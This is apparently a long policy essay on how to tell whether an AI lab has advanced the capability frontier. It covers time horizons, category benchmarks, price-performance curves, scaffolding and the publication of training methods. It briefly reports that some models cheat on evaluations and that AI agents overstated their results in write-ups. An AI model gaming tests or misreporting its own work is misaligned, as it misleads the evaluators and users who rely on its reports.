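Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. With those two values, β is about 1 and the formula reduces to h / (h + t). The model's predicted chance of success on an eight-hour task was 59 / (59 + 480), or about 11%.

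The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. The AI's success rate also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

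*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time of time horizons at about 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months in the 2025 paper. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold a year, so a lead has to be expressed as a ratio. A model with a horizon 20% longer than its rival's is about one month ahead, and one with twice the horizon is 3.6 months ahead.

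A 20% lead may be too small to measure. METR's older task set became unreliable above 16 hours because it had too few long tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling rate, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than a year. METR's newer tasks extend the range, but Faisal notes that most of their human completion times are estimates.

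Errors in the human times matter more for conditions that set a fixed limit than for those that compare two models on the same tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis. Much of such an error would cancel out in a comparison, but not under a fixed limit such as a ban on models with horizons above 40 hours, where a model measured at 40 hours could have a true horizon of 17 or 92 hours.

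Equal ratios between time horizons don't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed the 30-minute mark long ago, so this mostly affects how to interpret the early part of the trend.

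METR's results also depend on which people it times. On some problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A rule that compared models with "human experts" would have to specify how well the experts knew the project.

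A lab could also train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, fell in the range of lengths that then separated the best models. A lab that trained on similar problems could solve one or two more of these tasks, which would lengthen its model's measured horizon considerably. A lab trying to avoid a lead could leave such problems out of training until the judge had finished.

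METR is not set up to judge whether each new model leads. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR does not promise to test every model. Its list of recent models without a published time horizon has included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If a condition applied on release day, someone would need to have a duty to test each model beforehand.

### Computer use in 2024

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic called it the first frontier model to offer this ability in a public test. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 14.9% from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. Claude reached 22% when allowed more steps, still well below the human score of about 72%.

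Under a best-in-any-category test, Claude's computer use was one of the clearest advances any lab made that year. Claude scored nearly twice as high as its nearest rival, though it still failed about six tasks in seven. Anthropic described the feature as experimental and often error-prone, and argued that it was better to release it while models were still fairly weak, so that people could find the safety problems before they became serious.

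That argument is reasonable, but a purely relative test can't account for it, because a 7-point lead counts the same at 15% as at 75%. A category could instead have a floor, an absolute level below which no lead counts. With a floor at half the human score, or 36%, the test would have allowed the release.

The floor would not have exempted models for long. By spring 2026, the best models scored above 70% on a corrected version of the benchmark, about level with people. Someone who thought in 2024 that opening up the category was the important step would say that the floor had exempted the only release that mattered. A floor therefore makes sense only in a rule about present danger, because it would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to stop labs from starting new lines of competition.

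### Coding agents and cybersecurity

In June 2026, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 2 points on Epoch's index. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on real software problems, it led by 80.3% to 58.6%. If advancing the frontier required a 3-point lead, Fable 5 would have qualified on SWE-Bench Pro but not on the index.

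Later that month OpenAI announced its own coding record. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work. Sol was just ahead of GPT-5.5, at 88.0, and further ahead of the Claude models that Anthropic had launched publicly. So even "coding" is too broad to have an obvious leader. OpenAI's safety document for Sol also disclosed that the model sometimes cheats. METR has people review suspicious runs because anyone judging by scores alone could mistake cheating for a lead.

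Cybersecurity is a stronger case for a separate category, because a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws can do harm even if it is ordinary at everything else. Epoch now calculates a separate cybersecurity score. Mantell and Stewart reported that, on this scale, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was about level with the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. A lab that leads in this category therefore has perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similarly capable model.

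Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public because of its cybersecurity ability, may have had effects that are visible outside benchmarks. In *The Epoch Brief* of July 2026, Epoch described a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos appeared and took it as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. The spike is suggestive, but the number of disclosures also depends on how many people are looking and which tools they use, so it can't be used to score a single model. It also reflects defensive work, at least in part, since people disclose flaws to get them fixed.

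### Whether automated AI research should count for more

A lead in most capability categories gives a lab a better product, but a lead in AI research also helps it build its next model faster and so take the lead in every other category. This is the main argument for giving AI research extra weight, and its strength depends on how much one model's research ability speeds up the development of the next.

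Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links. Better models do more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second link could fail if researchers run short of computing power for experiments, however many AI assistants they have. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes the first link much stronger than he had believed. He also thinks Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up rules out the most pessimistic views about computing bottlenecks in the second link, but not the more plausible view that bottlenecks will appear later. He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, and that runaway acceleration afterwards is more likely but far from inevitable.

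The twofold figure comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that month that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. However, METR cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

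OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Models do much less well on direct tests of research ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also claimed more in their write-ups than their results supported. Two newer models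 did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

Other tests support the same conclusion. In CRUX, a Princeton project covered in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), agents wrote papers on unpublished research questions, and the people who had worked on those questions graded the papers and rejected them. METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own work. According to Faisal, none was good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

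Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that standard measures greatly exaggerate what AI does inside the labs. Using data from the companies, Naam put the 80% time horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates are extrapolations, and employees may give AI some tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. Still, real research is messier than the tasks Kwa and colleagues tested. Their longer tasks averaged 3.2 on a 16-point messiness scale, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point cut the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

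These findings conflict less than they seem to. Epoch tested whether AI can replace a researcher from start to finish, and METR estimated how much it speeds up all of a company's researchers. AI can double the pace of research by doing the engineering, even if it produces no good ideas. That acceleration already justifies treating research as a separate category. AI's failed attempts at invention are also a reason to doubt forecasts that research will soon run without people.

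Giving research extra weight in an average is a poor way to account for a lead in that category. In the invented example, the research specialist trails both rivals on a plain average of the three categories. If research counts four times as much as each of the others, the specialist leads with an average of 56.7 against 55 for each rival, but it doesn't lead if research counts three times as much. Nobody has a principled way to choose between those weights. A separate limit on research ability avoids that choice and stops a lab from offsetting a strong research score with weak results elsewhere.

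### Narrow and broad categories

The limit would still need a definition of AI research, and agents' results vary widely across research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). A lab with the best agent for watching training runs could advertise a lead in automated research. If a regulator objected, the lab could deny the lead by pointing to inference coding or Epoch's invention test.

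Broad categories mostly help a lab deny that it is ahead. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models a mixture of Epoch's own work, including graphic design and research planning. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. On the narrower benchmarks that Lee analysed that autumn, Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software. Either company could therefore use accurate figures to claim a lead when talking to customers and a tie when talking to critics.

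Very narrow categories have the opposite problem. With enough of them, every competent lab leads in at least one, and a rival can always find a violation. They also overrepresent capabilities that are easy to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found its clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and labs can use those checks to train models. Categories based on the available benchmarks would include many kinds of coding and hardly anything about judgment.

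A workable list of categories would probably be short and start from particular harms, such as breaking into computer systems or speeding up AI research. The judge would choose several tests for each category, keep some secret, and fix the rule for combining the scores before seeing any of them. A lab could still argue about where cybersecurity ends and ordinary programming begins, but it would have to do so before knowing which answer favoured its model.

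## Cheaper, faster and easier-to-use products

If only the highest score counts as advancing the frontier, Claude Fable 5.2 qualifies for its top result on the Intelligence Index, which cost an average of $26.54 per task, but a model that scores nearly as high for a dollar per task does not. Few people will pay $26 for an answer, and for everyone else the cheaper model may be the bigger advance.

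To take price into account, one can treat the frontier as a curve instead of a single level. Let F(p) be the best score that any available model reaches at a cost of p or less per task. F never falls as p rises, because a customer with more money can still choose a cheap model. Its highest point is the capability frontier in the usual sense. A new model that costs c per task moves the curve if:

M(model) > F(c) + d

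*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calls this curve the price-performance Pareto frontier. It consists of the models whose scores nobody can beat without paying more. If time is also limited, F becomes the best score within a given cost and number of minutes.

### Moving the curve without a new high

OpenAI moved the curve in September 2026 without setting a record. The table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

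| Model | Points below GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | $3.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | $0.72 |

Among these models, a customer with $1.10 to spend on each task could previously get within 5 points of GPT-6 Astra's score. GPT-6.1 Sol cut the gap to 1 point at 72 cents per task. OpenAI could have launched it without breaking a promise not to exceed the best existing score.

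In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI had kept Sol's prices at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the change would not have been visible from the price list alone. But on a separate index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor, mainly because it left out key facts more often on one of the tests.

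The 15% figure probably exaggerates how far the curve moved, because GPT-6 Astra was never a cheap way to reach its score. At launch it scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, but cost 2.5 times as much per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Less than four weeks later, a new edition of the index put Astra about 6 points ahead of Sol. Astra cost $3.26 per task in that edition, compared with $1.67 in the older one, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* uses. A lab could cite the new edition to argue that Astra was a clear improvement over Sol, or the older one to argue that it only matched Sol at a higher price.

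### How fast the curve moves

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the best current estimate of the trend. Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, a 75% score on the science test GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

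The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. It falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. At the average rate of decline, Fable 5.2's $26.54 result would cost about $2 after one year.

Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the quality-adjusted price of the tokens people bought fell about 70% a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated that list prices of models on sale from January 2025 to July 2026 fell only about 40% a year, and couldn't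 establish any fall in the price of a completed task. But the data on completed tasks covered just 14 of the 87 models that Epoch found on the cost frontier. Market averages are useful for measuring inflation, but the cheapest model at each level is more relevant to a restraint condition, because those models make up the curve.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers used larger models and longer reasoning. One company can therefore raise the best available performance by spending more to run its model, while another makes lower levels of performance cheaper to reach.

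A lab can also move the curve without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, and the rest of the fall to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. A lab that sells at a loss lowers the price further. The judge should use the price customers pay if the condition is about access. The lab's own costs are a better measure of technical progress, but outsiders rarely know them.

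A zero margin, which would ban any movement of the curve, is unworkable because costs are falling so fast. A lab that halves the cost of its existing abilities every three months is only keeping pace with the cheapest models, yet each cheaper release could move the curve. The ban would therefore block a large share of ordinary product updates.

### When cheap attempts become ability

A model that costs less per attempt can have more attempts. If each one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a reliable checker recognises a right answer, the chance of success in n attempts is:

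1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a probability p of 20% of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 13 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^13, or about 94.5%. After a thirteenfold fall in price, those 13 attempts cost as much as a single attempt, with its 20% chance, did a year earlier.

This can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. Suppose Alder sells a model that solves a task 20% of the time for $1 per attempt, and Birch sells one that solves it 60% of the time for $10 per attempt. Each company's customer can always tell whether an answer is correct.

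| Budget | Alder's chance of success | Birch's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | Cannot afford an attempt |
| $5 | 67% | Cannot afford an attempt |
| $10 | 89% | 60% |
| $30 | 99.9% | 94% |

Alder's model is much worse on a single attempt, so it would pass a test based on ordinary benchmark scores. But it is well ahead when measured by what $10 can achieve. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports the same effect in real models, where many attempts by a weaker model sometimes beat a single attempt by a stronger one and can cost less.

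Without a checker, the advantage mostly disappears, because someone who picks one of the 13 answers at random still has a 20% chance of being right. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that extra samples make a useful answer more likely to appear but no easier to recognise.

If a checker approves some wrong answers, it limits how far repeated attempts can raise the success rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for the success rate when a user chooses at random among the approved answers. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, and the checker approves every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of producing an approved right answer and an 8% chance of producing an approved wrong one. On average, 20 out of 28 approved answers are right, so the success rate cannot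 exceed about 71% however many attempts are made, and it already reaches 70% with thirteen.

Repeated attempts at the same problem also tend to fail together. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculated 61% from the model's actual record, a lower figure because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. In the extreme case, a model with a 20% average always solves one task in five and never solves the rest, so 13 attempts solve no more tasks than one attempt does.

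Using other models doesn't fully solve either problem. A second model in Iyengar's data mostly did poorly on the same problems as the first, and on another mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight AI judges. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a small model that got 52% of easier geometry problems right on one attempt and 90% right at least once in 16 attempts. On harder sets, the paper's method for choosing among the answers achieved only 13% to 29% of the improvement over majority voting that a perfect choice would have given.

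Cheaper models matter most for tasks whose results are easy to check, because a user can make many attempts and keep one that works. A computer can verify a formal proof, and an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, though failed attempts on a live system may alert its defenders. A hundred drafts of a business strategy are less useful to someone who can't tell which is best. For dangerous abilities whose results are easy to check, an evaluator should test what a model can do for a fixed sum of money, not just in one attempt.

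### ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1

ChatGPT made language models easier to use, which mattered more than its being free. Anybody could open a web page, type a question in ordinary language and ask a follow-up. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, using a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished its original training early that year. Programmers could already pay to use closely related models, usually for a few cents per answer or less. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT's model further on conversations, so the model had changed as well as the interface.

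The public boom and the rush among OpenAI's rivals that followed ChatGPT's release were far out of proportion to any gain in the model's underlying ability. ChatGPT may not even have been the best chatbot at the time, since Anthropic already had the first Claude but had not released it. A test based on the highest score would have given little reason to object to the release. The price curve would have shown that the product was free, but not most of what made it important.

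To detect a change like that, a judge would have to measure what untrained people can do with a system, for instance by giving them an hour and a set of tasks. Such a test is slow and expensive, and its result would depend on who took part. Under this test, a well-designed menu would also count as an advance in AI, which some people would find absurd. Anyone mainly worried about racing should probably accept that, because the most consequential launch so far was largely an advance of this kind.

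The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, when OpenAI's o1 was already on sale. R1 scored about 3 points below o1 on Epoch's index, but it was much cheaper and more open. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens at launch, compared with $60 for o1. It also let anyone download, modify and sell the model, and showed users the full reasoning text, while OpenAI showed only a summary. Reasoning models already existed, but a cheap one that people could run on their own machines and whose reasoning they could read was new.

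Zhu found that half of the fall in quality-adjusted prices over 18 months came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini both entered the index in February, so that month's drop can't be credited to DeepSeek alone.

Releasing a model's weights makes such a move hard to undo. A company can raise the price of a closed model or withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Other firms can host those weights and compete on price. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models occupied most of the low- and mid-cost parts of the curve in November 2025, with closed models at the top. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If the closed labs promised not to move the curve, developers of open models would still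 move most of it.

### Tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding falls between a better model and a better product. In the example, the software that runs a model 13 times and checks each answer is a simple scaffold, and it raises the success rate from 20% to 94.5% without changing the model's weights.

Coding scores usually measure a model and its scaffold together. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 67 points in OpenAI's Codex software and Claude Fable 5.1 70 points in Anthropic's Claude Code. Because each model ran in its own maker's software, the scores don't show how much of the 3-point gap came from the models. Settings also affect scores, and higher effort doesn't always help. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points higher on the coding index at "xhigh" effort than at "max".

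If a restraint condition covers only new weights, a lab can freely keep improving the scaffold around an old model. But covering every scaffold would be unfair to the lab, because a start-up might build a tool that makes the lab's model far more capable without the lab's involvement. A reasonable compromise is to hold a lab responsible for the tools it supplies and to require a new test when it makes a major change to them. At launch, the judge should also test the model with the best publicly available scaffold, because customers will try it too.

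### Ordinary competition or money for the next model

Some people see cheaper and easier products as ordinary competition. On this view, selling an existing ability for less gives nobody anything that money couldn't already buy, and many people benefit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) provides some support by analogy, although it is about the cost of training. It distinguishes an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, which lets everyone reach a higher level with the same money. Because of the performance effect, the biggest investors still tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, so it makes sense to watch those investors.

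But Pilz and colleagues also warn that dangerous abilities spread as costs fall. A model that can design a weapon poses a different threat when each design costs $10 instead of $10,000. Even someone who regards cheap products as harmless competition should want an exception for a short list of dangerous abilities.

The opposing view is that popular products pay for stronger models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "lower prices lead to much more use" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But after a thirteenfold price cut, revenue rises only if use grows more than thirteenfold. Still, labs' spending has grown enormously. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Investors can supply some of that money, but a lab with a widely used product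 can attract them more easily.

Cheap models may also speed up research directly, since a lab can run more of them for the same money. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart reported that, by an upper estimate, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. Most would presumably do other work, but even a small share could run many experiments.

Ordinary competition between products adds further pressure, which can accelerate the field. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that when better models appear, existing ones lose customers but rarely get cheaper. Epoch AI argues that companies with small leads must keep developing better models or compete on other services.

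The funding view explains progress more convincingly, but it doesn't follow that a lab should promise not to move the price curve. Such a promise would deny people cheap tools while leaving the lab free to earn the same money from an expensive product. It would be better to limit what the money buys, for example through Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on compute for capabilities research. Those who see only ordinary competition can keep a condition on the highest score and exempt cheaper models from everything except fixed-budget tests for dangerous abilities. GPT-6.2 Sol would then need to pass those tests, but its low price would not count against OpenAI.

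## Publishing training methods and research findings

A lab can advance the frontier without having the best model. Suppose Alder's models always trail Birch's, but Alder publishes a way to halve the cost of training. Birch adopts it and sets a record months earlier than it otherwise would have. Alder would still not count as advancing the frontier under any test of its own models, whether by score, compute, loss or price.

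The most obvious way for a lab to help its rivals is to publish a method they can copy. It can also show that something is possible without explaining how, so rivals learn that it is worth looking for. Revealing what failed can save rivals from trying it themselves. If a lab called Birch has ten approaches to try at three weeks each, and only one works, it will need 5.5 attempts on average, or 16.5 weeks. If a rival lab, Alder, identifies five of the approaches that fail, the average drops to three attempts, or nine weeks, without Alder revealing which one works. A lab that reveals only its progress teaches rivals no technique, but a company that discovers it is behind may spend more or test less.

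The most detailed evidence on these effects concerns the spread of models like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in May 2020. In *Publication decisions for large language models, and their impacts*, Cottier (2022) found that publishing algorithmic details and training settings did more to spread the technology than publishing code, datasets or trained models. That ranking may be out of date, because few strong models were available to download in 2022 and developers can now use such models to generate training data for their own.

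### What Anthropic said it would publish

In its *Core views* of 8 March 2023, Anthropic wrote of its capabilities research that "we generally don't publish this kind of work", because it did not want to speed up progress. It defined capabilities research as work that makes AI systems better at any sort of task, including making language models more efficient or improving reinforcement learning algorithms. It also aimed to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing anything.

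The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and the definition allows for more because Anthropic put algorithms that make models more helpful, honest and harmless in a separate category, "alignment capabilities". One example was Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, so that training needs fewer human judgments. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic cited Constitutional AI, which it had published as safety research, as an early sign of the feedback loop that could make AI progress especially fast.

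In a forum discussion of the document, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company didn't consider any research area automatically safe to publish. The company weighed each release's safety benefit against the risk of acceleration and had a formal review for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to discuss the criteria in detail, so outsiders can't check how Anthropic applies them.

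Anthropic has since kept its training methods fairly private. The technical report on Claude 3, for instance, did not give the size of the models or the amount of training data. The company has been much more open about how to get better results from a finished model. In November 2024 it released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data and tools, and a month later it published a guide to building agents. In June 2025 it described a research system in which one Claude model directs several others. The system beat a single Claude model by 90% on an internal test.

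These publications help customers use Claude, but they also help other companies build better agents. At least the work on the research system looks like capabilities research under Anthropic's broad 2023 definition. The company seems to have followed the statement for training methods but not for scaffolding.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's loss falls as developers increase its size, its training data and the compute they use. OpenAI researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, published an influential set of scaling laws in January 2020. According to these laws, developers with ten times as much compute should train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much data. Anthropic later wrote that these results were part of the justification for training GPT-3.

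According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to follow OpenAI, but they seem to have been held back because they didn't see how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictable the gains from scaling would be. Cottier, who wrote the study, identified nine such models developed after May 2020 and thought the publicity around GPT-3 had sped up their development. If so, seeing a large model work may have persuaded rivals more than the scaling formula did, since the formula had been public for four months before OpenAI described GPT-3.

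DeepMind corrected the formula in March 2022. Its researchers found that developers should increase model size and training data at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. By the usual approximation, training took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, the test of undergraduate knowledge.

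Meta applied the correction within a year. Its largest LLaMA model, released in February 2023, had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost the same ratio as Chinchilla. Any lab with the data could do the same on its next training run without inventing anything.

The correction also suggests that the 2020 laws had led some developers to waste compute. In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced a 530-billion-parameter model that they had trained on only 270 billion tokens. A persuasive but wrong paper can slow rivals for a while, though no lab could base a restraint policy on that.

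Delaying publication can slow rivals too. DeepMind finished training Gopher about a year before publishing the paper, and Cottier thought the delay had probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and its charts showed that accuracy rose with both more of this training and more time to think about each answer. Rivals learned from this that the approach worked and roughly what to research. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

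DeepSeek offered a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. In January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's announcement, it released R1 with a paper explaining the method. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a simple program checks them. Each answer then gets a training signal:

signal = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

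Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with positive signals more likely. DeepSeek reported that this kind of training, without worked examples of reasoning, raised one model's score on a hard school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

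The paper also included a section on failures, which reported that DeepSeek had tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and using a search method like those in game-playing programs. Neither had worked well enough at scale. A lab considering either approach could now skip it or at least start with more caution. Within days of the release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model on number puzzles for less than $30.

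DeepSeek published the core of its training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so DeepSeek's speed can't all be credited to o1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar approach in the same week that R1 was released. OpenAI's announcement probably gave both companies more confidence to spend on the idea, but it isn't clear how much sooner they finished because of it.

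### Human feedback and research with two purposes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as research on making AI do what people want. People pick the better of two outputs from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. OpenAI applied it to language models over the next few years and to ChatGPT in 2022.

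Anthropic published its own version as safety research in April 2022, along with data on people's choices. Meta, a competitor, used that data in developing Llama 2, which it released 15 months later, in July 2023.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call such side effects "capabilities externalities", meaning increases in general ability that come from trying to improve a safety metric. They propose that researchers measure how much a method improves its safety metric and how it affects general capabilities, for example by testing accuracy on typical tasks. A method passes easily if it makes a model better at recognising unfamiliar inputs without improving its general capabilities. If both scores rise, the researchers must show that the balance between safety and capabilities has improved. More cautious researchers would avoid any noticeable gain in capabilities.

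RLHF does badly under the cautious version, because people asked to pick the better answer usually pick the more capable one. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest training models on lasting human values instead of task preferences. They also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study certain problems, since plenty of neglected safety work doesn't require doing so and others will advance capabilities anyway. Anthropic took nearly the opposite view in 2023, arguing that some safety methods can be tested only on large models.

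The test's result depends heavily on how researchers measure capability. When OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions, people strongly preferred the new model's outputs, but its scores on several standard language benchmarks fell slightly. A researcher who measured only those benchmarks would have found no capabilities externality, even though the technique later helped make ChatGPT usable.

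Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious safety methods use the same ingredients. He also argued that other developers would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

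A critic in the comments thought the effect was far larger, arguing that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well. The critic later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as evidence that this alternative made a much worse product, but the claim that Bing had been trained without RLHF was another commenter's guess.

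The two disagreed less once they compared figures. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the investment ChatGPT attracted would be three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI.

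Neither figure measures the effect of publishing RLHF. The estimate of a few days covers Christiano's own work, and the estimate of weeks covers a product that also depended on a stronger model and a better interface. The critics are right that RLHF helped sell chatbots, but they haven't shown that it mainly sped up products and did little for safety.

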